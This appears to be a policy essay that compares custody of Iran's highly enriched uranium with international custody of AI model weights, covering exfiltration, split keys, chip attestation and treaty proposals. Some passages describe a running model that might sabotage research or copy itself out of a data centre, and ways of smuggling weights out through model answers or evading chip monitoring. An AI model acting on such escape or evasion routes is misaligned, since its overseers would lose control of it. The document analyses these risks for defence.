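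The memorandum gave the parties 60 days. Iran accused the United States of breaking it by opening a shipping lane outside Iranian control in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires*. Iran attacked ships there, and the United States resumed bombing. The memorandum expired on 17 August, and MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports that the planned peace talks never took place. By the end of August, the American government had told mediators that Trump no longer wanted the memorandum, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Weiss's *Trump nixes return to Iran framework as talks halt* (2026).

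### Why the fuel bank could not simply take it

Grossi supported the Kazakh offer by pointing to the fuel bank and saying "we have a place where this could be stored safely". The bank stores uranium hexafluoride, the same form as Iran's 60% stock. But Al Bayan's *فاينانشال تايمز: كازاخستان تعرض استلام اليورانيوم الإيراني* notes that the bank has no licence for HEU, and that Kazakhstan would need a separate legal framework and dedicated facilities. The host agreement covers uranium enriched to at most 4.95%, and the IAEA describes Ulba as a licensed site equipped to store, transport and process LEU.

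The licence reflects the danger of a chain reaction. One of the bank's cylinders, filled with uranium enriched to 60%, would contain more than 900 kg of uranium-235, and a chain reaction could start inside it. To prevent this, operators keep HEU in small, narrow vessels, which let more neutrons escape, and space the vessels apart. Storage space would not be an obstacle, because a standard cylinder approved for any enrichment holds about 25 kg of hexafluoride and Iran's stock would fill fewer than 30 of them.

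Guarding them would be harder. IAEA security guidance puts HEU in its strictest category once it contains 5 kg of uranium-235, and Iran's stock contains about 53 times that amount. Ordinary reactor fuel is in the lowest category. Daulet Asanov, an environmental scientist who monitors industrial hazards in Oskemen, told RFE/RL that other states or organisations might want the material and that even drones could now destroy infrastructure.

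Kazakhstan's main advantage as a host, its lack of an enrichment plant, also matters much less for HEU. Uranium enriched to 60% can be used in a crude bomb without further enrichment, so protecting it would depend on Kazakhstan's guards and on how quickly other governments reacted.

Kazakhstan could still store the uranium if it built a separate vault under a new agreement or diluted the uranium on arrival. Dilution would remove most of the danger, but Kazakhstan could then no longer return the uranium at its original enrichment. Sending LEU to Iran instead might be an acceptable compromise. In 2015, NS Energy reported a suggestion that Iran might one day contribute some of its own LEU to the fuel bank.

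### The position in late 2026

A custodian would first have to know how much uranium there is. The IAEA normally relies on an earlier measurement and uses seals, cameras and frequent visits to show that nobody has moved or changed the material since. It calls this continuity of knowledge. Once continuity is lost, inspectors have to find and measure everything again.

In a restricted report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's HEU more than a year earlier and could not rule out diversion. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that inspectors cannot verify another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Kazakhstan's offer covered only the 60% material, so Iran would have kept this larger stock after a transfer.

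The best information on the HEU comes from before the strikes. On 9 June 2025 a satellite photographed a truck taking 18 blue containers into the tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA suspects that they held HEU and thinks more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium may be there, according to CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (2026). The article still described the stock as unverified on 4 December. Some may also remain at Natanz, and the bombing may have destroyed some. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) cites a CNN report that Iran had collapsed tunnels and mined the approaches, which might later help it claim that it could not reach the uranium.

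If Iran now handed over 380 kg and said that the bombs had destroyed the rest, the missing 60.9 kg would contain 36.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one and a half significant quantities. The custodian could weigh every cylinder correctly and still be unable to tell whether Iran had kept enough for a weapon. Inspectors would also have to search the damaged sites, and Iran has kept them out. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a hostile editorial by The Jewish Press, quotes a later remark by Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while it is unwilling to condemn the attacks.

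Iran has also ruled out a transfer for now. Its foreign ministry did so on 9 November, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran’s agenda* (2026). Two days later RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) quoted Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's security council, as saying that Iran would not remove "a single atom" and had told Russia so. Diluting the uranium in Iran may still be possible, since Rezaei had not ruled it out in October, according to Outlook India's *Iran Nuclear Deal*. On 24 November an Iranian diplomat said in RIA Novosti's *Иран хочет оставить обогащенный уран у себя под надзором МАГАТЭ* (2026) that the uranium would stay under full Iranian sovereignty and IAEA supervision. The IAEA would then be applying safeguards to the uranium, not taking custody of it.

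### What made 2015 different

Iran let its uranium go in 2015 because it wanted sanctions relief and natural uranium more. Sanctions had cut its oil exports roughly in half, and it had far more low-enriched uranium than it could use. It also received its side of the exchange quickly. The natural uranium came around the time the ship sailed and sanctions relief came within three weeks, whereas under the 2009 proposal Iran would have waited a year for its fuel. Because Iran kept some enrichment, its leaders could present the shipment as the sale of a surplus. Both sides accepted Russia as the buyer, so nobody had to find a neutral custodian.

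Most of these conditions no longer hold. Trump wants Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, although Iran is studying a Qatari and Pakistani plan that would let it enrich to 3.67% in exchange for some sanctions relief. The two sides disagree about who should move first. Rezaei wants the United States to lift its naval blockade, ease sanctions and release frozen assets before negotiations begin. The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stock and not resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*.

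The American withdrawal of 2018 makes any such exchange harder. The United States can restore sanctions quickly, as it did then, but Iran would need years and working centrifuges to replace the uranium it had shipped. After two bombing campaigns, Iranian leaders may also value the 60% uranium as a deterrent, which natural uranium and money cannot replace. A return clause like Turkey's would address Iran's fear of another American exit, but the United States would find it much harder to accept now than in 2010, because the custodian would be returning highly enriched uranium.

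## How AI model weights differ from fissile material

If Iran had handed over 380 kg of its uranium in 2026, the custodian would have known how much it received but not how much Iran had kept. A custodian of AI model weights would always be in that position, because anyone with access to a file can copy it without removing anything from the original.

Thousands of specialised chips, often running for months, train a large AI model by processing large amounts of text and other data and adjusting the model's weights slightly at each step. The finished weights are stored as ordinary data, and a trillion of them at one byte each would take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. Running the finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

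Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's knowledge and remove its safeguards, such as a refusal to help make weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that removing safeguards takes minutes and a few dozen training examples. A developer that keeps the weights and only answers requests over the internet can watch for misuse and cut users off. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), weights are the product of billions of dollars of training and could enable significant harm if somebody stole or altered them.

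Most of the engineering work on keeping the weights of the most powerful models under strict control assumes that the developer will be the custodian, but some writers want an international body to take that role. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, including one by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control.

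| Property | Fissile material | Model weights | Effect on custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A kilogram can be in only one place | Every copy works as well as the original | A deposit takes nothing away from the depositor |
| Detection | Radiation and stray particles | No physical trace outside the computer | Inspectors cannot search for hidden copies |
| Accounting | What enters a plant must match what leaves | Copying uses up nothing | Inspectors must count chips and computing time instead |
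| Theft | A thief has to carry it out | A thief can send it over a network | Guards must control data lines as well as doors |
| Release | The user needs the material itself | The user may need only the model's answers | A custodian can supply the use and keep the file |
| Making more | Needs uranium and large plants | Needs less computing power each year | Custody gains time, and less of it each year |
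| Owners | At first, governments | Mostly private companies | Governments have little of their own to deposit |
| Behaviour | Passive | Passive in storage, active when running | The custodian may have to guard against the model |

### Copies, deletion and release

When Iran shipped 11 tonnes of uranium to Russia in 2015, it could replace the uranium only by repeating years of enrichment, but a company that deposits its model weights and keeps a copy can still do everything it could do before. The deposit may add to the danger, since the weights can now be stolen from one more place.

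A custodian of weights has one advantage over a custodian of uranium. It can identify exactly what it has received by computing a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the file. Weighing uranium cylinders is less precise. But every copy of the file has the same hash, so the custodian can't use it to tell how many copies exist.

To rule out a hidden copy, the owner would have to prove that it had deleted every other copy. Inspectors can watch a company wipe or shred its disks, but this proves only that the copies on those disks are gone. They would not detect a copy that an employee had made a year earlier and taken elsewhere. The IAEA faces a similar problem in Iran, where it has lost continuity of knowledge, meaning its record of the nuclear material has gaps. It can at least look for the uranium and measure it again, whereas a new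 search for a file would have to cover every disk on which someone might have stored it.

The record therefore has to begin before the weights exist. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world to compute hashes of everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and a secure facility would check it without revealing it to the auditor. A separate device would remove signals hidden in the timing of messages or in their address labels. If the system worked, it could show that no copy had left through the cables, though guards would still have to stop people carrying out disks. Nobody has built it, but the designers think a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few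 months.

Encryption could reduce what inspectors have to verify. If the weights were readable only inside the chips that run them and encrypted everywhere else, destroying the key would make every copy useless. Inspectors would still have to be sure that nobody had copied the key or extracted the readable weights beforehand. No publicly known method can yet prove to a distrustful outsider that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

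*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy tests for trained models, counts both sharing weights with one known partner and publishing them openly as releases that nobody can withdraw. The IAEA's power to call for the return of misused material would have little value for weights, because the recipient could return the file and keep a copy.

A reactor cannot run on fuel that stays in the vault, so every nuclear custodian eventually had to give up the material to make it useful. A custodian of weights does have an advantage here, because it can run the model itself and send out only the answers. The privacy paper points out that people outside such a service can ask only a limited number of questions and cannot inspect the model directly.

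### What inspectors could count

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that centrifuges producing weapons-grade uranium scatter particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and finds no obvious counterpart in AI. Missing uranium also leaves a shortfall in a plant's accounts, whereas copying model weights does not, because it uses up no raw material.

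Small accounting errors also matter more for weights than for fissile material. The IAEA can tolerate some uncertainty in its measurements because a few grams of plutonium are not enough to make a bomb. Weights have no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that could be enough for a bomb, because a single copy contains the whole model.

Chips are easier to count than model weights because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the advanced ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear-related equipment that the main supplier countries control. By comparison, some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Chips are harder than uranium to detect at a border because they are not radioactive, but inspectors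 could give each one an identifier and check where it is.

They could then check what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the computing work a data centre declares with the total it could have done, as estimated from power meters. This comes closest to the balance kept for uranium. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or a million chip-days, and its declared work accounts for 900,000 of them. The missing 100,000 chip-days could have been used for a secret training run on 1,000 chips for the whole period.

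The same method would miss someone running a hidden copy of a model. A terabyte of weights might need about ten high-end chips to run, which over 100 days is 1,000 chip-days, or 0.1% of the total. A few servers in an ordinary building would not appear in the accounts. The method is designed for work that uses thousands of chips for months, so it can limit the training of new models and their use on a very large scale, but it cannot show who has a copy of an existing model.

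Inspectors might also verify how a developer made its model. In the method described in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the developer reports hashes of its training data, code and weights. It later gives the originals to computers that both sides trust, which check whether the training produces those weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that each chip could occasionally save a snapshot of its memory to reveal unreported training, and estimates that this is one to five years away.

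Little of this equipment is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. It cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely enough. Baker and colleagues expect both the on-chip features and the external devices to remain open to evasion until research advances. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready, though less certain to work.

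Baker's earlier study is more hopeful, concluding that preparation could reduce the main foreseeable problems to ones that governments managed in nuclear arms control. It finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear systems. But the study is about verifying rules on large-scale training. According to the study, IAEA inspectors also repeatedly missed secret plants while safeguards concentrated on declared ones, and a secret copy of a file would be far harder to find.

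### Theft over a network

A thief can copy model weights from another country but has to get into the storage site to take plutonium. Copying also leaves the owner's file in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft, whereas missing plutonium would show up in one.

Security specialists grade the protection of model weights on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. At level 4 it can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state-level attackers, and at level 5 it could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations.

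Published policies have aimed lower than that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard then used by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The standard was meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that attack broadly without a particular target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against theft by states. The evaluation gave Anthropic 10% on one criterion because the company had set no measurable threshold for containment. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

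*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents security level 5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Developers would cut the network off from the outside world and keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves within it. The draft starts with what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

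The large size of weight files helps the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. At 10 GB a day, a thief using the entire allowance would need 100 days to take a terabyte. Text compresses much better than weights, so a tight limit need not inconvenience ordinary users much. Thiergart and colleagues would build such a limit into the physical connections and send anything larger on encrypted disks. A thief could still hide pieces of the file in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* aims to extend the time needed for such covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

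As in the nuclear schemes, an international custodian would also be exposed to its host state, which could seize the chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to protect against physical attacks. In the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, based on interviews and a workshop with specialists, a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights comes eighth in importance, but engineers have yet to design and build it. (Some of the agenda's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI developers, as the paper discloses.)

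### Published weights and the falling cost of recreation

No custodian can recover weights that a developer has already published. Gomes reports that the model-sharing website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions of some on home computers. Gomes argues that restricting such models without offering a supervised alternative drives users to smugglers, foreign providers and unmonitored copies. The evidence for this is strongest for chips and already widespread models, and weaker for the most powerful unpublished models, which are the ones a custodian would want.

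Those models lose their exclusivity in another way, as other developers learn to make comparable ones. This is the sharpest contrast with plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 8 kg of it loses only about half a gram in two years. A stored quantity large enough for a bomb will still be large enough for as long as any treaty is likely to last.

Suppose instead that the vault contains the weights of a model that took 36,000 chips 100 days to train. Developers keep finding more efficient training methods. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after two years a competitor could match the model with 4,000 chips running for 100 days. If it falls sixfold a year, 1,000 chips would be enough. Better chips would reduce both numbers further.

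Threefold is close to the 2024 central estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, that range gives about 1,300 to 11,000 chips in the example. Epoch's work in late 2025 suggested somewhat faster progress. The 2024 estimate was also based on how well models up to 2023 predicted text, so it may not apply to the abilities that would worry a custodian.

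A more direct measure is how far open-weight models, whose weights are published, lag behind the most capable models. Epoch estimated this lag at about a year in late 2024 and at around three months on average in October 2025. The lag depends on the test used and on whether leading open developers keep publishing their weights. If it stays between three months and a year, anyone could download a model comparable to the deposited one within about a year, and perhaps much sooner.

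Custody could still be useful despite this trend, because a delay of a few months could be enough to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences. But a custodian of weights could not rely on one large deposit, as the IAEA fuel bank does, and would need every new leading model from every developer able to make one. The same trend weakens controls on chips, since a secret project eventually needs too few of them to attract attention.

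### Private owners and models that can act

Zaidi and Dafoe list private ownership among the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology, which governments funded and controlled. In 1946 the American government could offer its plants to an international authority because it owned them. A government that wanted to deposit model weights today would usually have to persuade, pay or compel a company.

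The company would also need the model every day. The plutonium stores of the 1970s were meant for material that no reactor yet needed, whereas developers often use the most powerful models to earn money or do research. A vault that prevented this use would be very expensive for the owner. A custodian could avoid this cost by running the model for the owner, but it would then have to operate large data centres reliably, a much bigger job than guarding cylinders.

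A custodian of model weights would also have to run something that can act. Weights stored on a disk are passive, as plutonium in a can is. Once the model is running, it can write programs and, if its operators allow, send messages and control other software. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI accidents to be harder to manage than nuclear ones for the related reason that bombs and power plants, unlike AI, are not complex adaptive systems.

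A nuclear guard force watches for people trying to reach the material, while a custodian running a powerful model would also have to watch what the model was doing. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the data centre as a distinct kind of insider. Many defences against spies would also work against such a model, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests an arrangement that could help, in which the most capable model gives only very short answers to a weaker model's questions and the weaker model writes the full text for users.

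### Whether chips or weights are the counterpart

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology disagree about what corresponds to fissile material. Sastry and colleagues liken training to enrichment, a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, which would make the trained model the enriched product. Hatz describes other proposals that treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material, because both are scarce physical inputs that governments can track and withhold. Under one of these, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, participating states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits and restrict supplies to outsiders.

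For a custodian, chips are a closer counterpart to fissile material than weights are. Chips exist in limited numbers, each can be in only one place, and a government that gives some up has fewer left. Weights resemble fissile material mainly in the danger they pose once someone has done the difficult work of producing them. Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, however, because their owner can use them again for another model.

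Sastry and colleagues admit that published weights have no obvious nuclear parallel. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs fissile material. Someone who downloads a model's weights skips the expensive training and needs only moderate expertise and enough chips to run the model. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for strong security and for rules that take effect before powerful models are widely available. This difference also limits their own preferred approach, because controls on the chips needed for training do little about a model that has already been released.

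The other differences Zaidi and Dafoe describe are more political than physical. AI already has far more economic uses than nuclear technology had in the 1940s, and more people can develop it. Its dangers are harder to picture, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has demonstrated them. More nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being an advantage. This difference may be the most serious obstacle to custody, because a government would be giving up a lead it expected to grow. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI as more public than nuclear technology, but that is less true of the leading companies now, since they keep their best weights secret.

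Hatz defends the comparison despite these differences. In the works reviewed, writers use it to borrow concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, none of which requires the technologies to be alike. Learning that a nuclear method would fail for AI is also useful. These are good reasons to study the nuclear schemes, but they do not show that any particular part of them would work for AI. For example, the 1946 rule that made possession itself the violation depended on inspectors being able to find a mine or a plant. Inspectors could probably find a large undeclared data centre, but would have little chance of finding a copied file of weights.

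## What a custody scheme for model weights could take from the nuclear designs

Two recent plans for an international limit on AI would supervise chips and training but leave the weights of existing models with their owners. Neither provides for a custodian. Other proposals are closer to the nuclear schemes because they would create international bodies to inspect AI developers or replace them.

### What the proposals do with existing models

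*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead other countries in stopping anyone from building superintelligence. The paper defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty's main control is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Governments would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

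By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep running these models but would bar anyone from using more than 10²³ additional FLOP to train them. They explain that many of the models have published weights, so governments could not stop people from using them but could stop large modifications. They would apply the same rule to models whose weights are secret.

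The treaty's technical body could still end up holding weights. During an approved training run, the developer would have to give it copies of the unfinished and final models on request. The draft requires good security but has no rule on how long the body may keep these copies. The body could therefore collect the weights of many mid-sized models without anyone having negotiated the terms of custody.

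Scher and colleagues left existing models alone partly because, in August 2025, they did not think running those models would obviously help anyone build superintelligence. Models have become much more capable since then. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would need more invasive measures to control its use as well as its training. Custody of the weights would be one such measure.

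Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar limit on training and asks when governments should relax it. He expects that people could still freely use systems at least as powerful as today's, and the terms he recommends include no custodian for weights. He also mentions proposals in which governments hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. These keys would lock the machines rather than the weights, and Finke does not assume such keys will exist.

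*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would spread the benefits of AI and check that countries regulate their AI developers. Only countries that passed its checks could import advanced chips. The paper also outlines a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models at highly secure sites.

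A full monopoly would go further. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This is the nearest counterpart to the 1946 plan. Companies would have no weights from future models to deposit, but the proposal leaves open what to do about the models they already have. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues, who also draw on the 1946 plan, concede that international control would have serious consequences for sovereignty and has little modern precedent.

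### Title and deposit

Suppose a company in country A trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed limit, before the treaty came into force. The weights take up one terabyte, and the company has never published them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the company could keep running the model. Suppose governments instead decide that the model is too dangerous for one company to control and want an international custodian to hold it.

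The custodian wouldn't need to own the model. Euratom's experience suggests that governments should write the powers they want into the treaty, such as inspection and the right to order a deposit, and leave title with the company. Scher and colleagues take this approach to chips. Owners would have to keep any large cluster in a monitored building, but it would still belong to them. Those whose chips had to be moved could use them remotely.

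The fuel bank's rule on ownership would also be useful for model weights. The IAEA bought only uranium that it could release without a supplier's consent. An investor, a cloud provider or a government that controls exports may have rights over a model. The custodian would need all such parties to waive any right to block its decisions.

International Plutonium Storage would have taken only surplus plutonium. Under the same rule, an AI company could keep a model its customers use. The rule is better suited to a model that a company has trained but decided not to release, perhaps because tests showed it to be dangerous. The company would give up less by depositing such a model, although its own researchers might still want to use it.

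A threshold for training computation would at least avoid the argument over what counts as surplus. Every model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would have to go to the custodian, and a developer would know before starting whether its model qualified. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models below a fixed threshold. A test of what a model can do would be a better guide, though testers can run it only once the weights exist.

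The deposit would achieve little unless the custodian controlled every readable copy. It is too late to start monitoring the example model before its training, so the custodian would have to rely on the company's declaration, supervised deletion and the chance that an employee would report a hidden copy. Scher and colleagues propose making such reports easier by cancelling any contract that prevents employees from reporting violations and by offering whistleblowers and their families asylum. They note that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor IAEA safeguards protect informants from their own governments.

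### Splitting the key

Encryption can partly replace a vault for a stored file. It scrambles the weights so that nobody can read them without a key, which is a long number. The custodian could split the key into three shares, any two of which are enough to rebuild it, so that nobody could open the file with only one share. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979.

Suppose the key is 42. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. A computer picks a random number, say 58, and works out 42 + 58x for x = 1, 2 and 3:

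- Share 1 is 42 + 58 = 100.
- Share 2 is 42 + 116 = 158, which leaves 57.
- Share 3 is 42 + 174 = 216, which leaves 14.

The holders of shares 1 and 2 can subtract one from the other to find the step between them, 57 − 100 = −43, or 58 modulo 101. Going back one step from share 1 gives the key, 100 − 58 = 42. The other two pairs can recover it in a similar way. A single holder learns nothing, because for every possible key from 0 to 100, exactly one random number would have produced a share of 100. Real keys are usually 256 binary digits long, far too long to find by trying every possibility.

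Who holds the shares determines whether the custodian has any real power, but the arithmetic does not show who should hold them. In the table, B is a rival government.

| Holders | Shares needed | Who can open the file without the custodian | Who can block release alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, government A, custodian | Two | The company and A | Nobody |
| Government A, government B, custodian | Two | A and B | Nobody |
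| Government A, government B, custodian | Three | Nobody | A, B or the custodian |

The first arrangement is hardly custody, since the company and its own government could take the model back whenever they liked. In the second, A needs the agreement of either B or the custodian. The third gives each government a veto. Baruch refused to allow vetoes over punishment in 1946, but Scher and colleagues accept them. In their proposed treaty, the United States and China would start as the only members of the Executive Council, and each could block its decisions. Requiring only two of the three shares would prevent a deadlock, but B would then have to trust the custodian not to side with A.

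Companies already protect valuable secrets with split keys, so the mathematics works. The difficulty is in using them between rival governments. Ansari rates a related idea as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. Under that idea, several governments must jointly approve a training run, but its designers haven't settled who would sign or what happens when a signatory fails to answer. A custodian of stored weights would face both questions, though it would need signatures much less often.

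### Where to keep the file and the shares

Kazakhstan suits the fuel bank partly because it has no enrichment plant. The equivalent host for weights would be a country with few AI chips, but this would offer little protection, because a thief could send the file to a country with many. If the custodian also ran the model, the host would need a large data centre, so it would no longer have few chips.

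The 1946 plan spread plants and stocks among several countries so that seizing one site would not give the host a decisive lead. Spreading copies of a model would have the opposite effect, because each site would hold all the weights. A custody scheme could instead encrypt the weights and spread shares of the decryption key among countries. A government that seized one site would then get the encrypted file, a share that is useless on its own, or both, and would need a share from a second country to read the weights.

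Whoever hosts the weights could also sign the fuel bank agreement's terms on searches, locks and access with almost no changes. With a split key, the custodian would depend less on the host keeping those promises.

### Running the model without handing it over

A split key protects the weights only while nobody is using them. To run the model, some machine has to rebuild the key and decrypt the file, and whoever controls that machine could copy both. The 1946 plan had a comparable problem with leased reactor fuel, and its designers wanted reactors with no place to insert extra uranium. The counterpart here is a chip that can prove which software it is running, a feature known as attestation. A custodian might use it as follows:

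1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature.
3. It computes a hash of the programs it has loaded, signs the result and sends it to the shareholders of the model's key.
4. The shareholders compare the hash with a list of programs they have approved. If two of them are satisfied, each sends its share in a form that only this chip can read.
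5. The chip rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends out only the model's answers.

If someone changes the program so that it also copies the weights, the hash changes and the shareholders withhold their shares. The information barrier in the Trilateral Initiative worked on a similar principle, giving inspectors a reliable answer without showing them the secret object.

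Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has built-in keys, checks its software at start-up and can produce signed reports. These features exist mainly so that cloud customers can keep their data private from the company renting out the chip. Governments have better resources than most hackers and could take the chip apart. A series of attacks broke the security of Intel's earlier protected environment for ordinary processors, so Ansari thinks a version fit for treaties still needs research.

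The imagined model would need at least 13 H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each, but Ansari, relying on earlier work, found that the protection covered only one chip at a time. Nvidia had said that its next generation would support several. A foreign government would also have to trust that the manufacturer had not kept a copy of the built-in keys.

Ansari argues that governments should ask for hardware that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than wait for hardware that nobody can break. This is reasonable for chips that count computation, because inspectors who discover a broken seal still have time to react. It works less well for weights, because the thief may already have the file by the time an inspector finds the damage. At first, a custodian would have to rely mostly on guards, locked rooms and a limited connection to the outside world. Ansari rates physical inspection as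 ready for use now.

### Release

The fuel bank has the best rule for deciding on release. Its members agreed on the criteria before anyone asked for uranium, and one official applies them without a vote. Governments could likewise agree in advance to let a wider group of customers use the imagined model once independent testers have tried and failed to get certain kinds of dangerous help from it. They could also require certain defences first, such as repairs to software that the model can attack.

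Such criteria are hard to write. Finke describes one test in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful answers. None of them succeeded in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A criterion would have to specify who does the testing and for how long, and a model that passed could still be dangerous. Finke also considers making release depend on an absence of AI accidents, but notes that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause accidents on purpose.

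If the custodian runs the model itself, a customer can submit a statement of use like the one planned for the plutonium store, naming the users, the purpose and the period. The custodian can then monitor how the customer uses the model and cut off access if the statement is false. The IAEA could not have cut off access once a government had collected its plutonium.

Returning the file is a separate and final decision. A custodian that returned it on request, as under Euratom's rule on surpluses, would offer almost no protection. Under a safer rule, the custodian would return the file only when keeping it no longer serves a purpose, for instance because someone has published the weights of an equally capable model.

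Finke recommends that an agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a developer could match the imagined model after five years with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below the proposed limit on training, so inspectors could lawfully approve the run unless governments had also stopped research on better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues want.

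### Breach and hidden copies

If the 1946 rule on possession applied to model weights, any readable copy outside an approved machine would be a breach. Inspectors could hardly find the file itself, so they would have to look for chips that could run the model.

Scher and colleagues give a timetable for bringing chip clusters under supervision and estimate how fast a cluster of each size could train a model. The table applies both to the imagined model.

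| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to train the model again | Can run a copy? | When authorities would have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 4 months | Yes | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 years | Yes | Day 10 |
| 100 | 32 years | Yes | Day 100 |
| 16 | 200 years | Yes | Exempt; anything larger within two years |
| 1 | 3,200 years | No | Never |

The proposed monitoring would work much better against secret retraining than against a hidden copy. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without supervision. Together, 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 GB of memory, enough for the terabyte of weights. Scher and colleagues say the exemption might have to drop to eight chips. Eight have only 640 GB, but a version of the model compressed to half its size would still fit. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000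 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for 6,250 clusters of 16.

Monitoring would still limit the damage, because 16 chips can run only a few tasks at once. Some of the technology is fairly close to ready. Ansari reports that a few dozen servers could check where chips are by timing their replies to messages, for less than $1 million over several years. But existing chips would need new software, which their owners could decline to install. Chips that lose nearly all their speed when a licence expires would be a stronger tool, but they need more research, and many governments would object to letting another country switch off their computers.

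The 2010 Tehran Declaration left open who decides whether an owner may have its deposit back, and the custodian would face the same question if country A left the agreement. Returning the weights would give A the model just as the agreement collapsed, while keeping them would look like confiscation. If the key were split, A could not recover the model unless another holder of a key share agreed.

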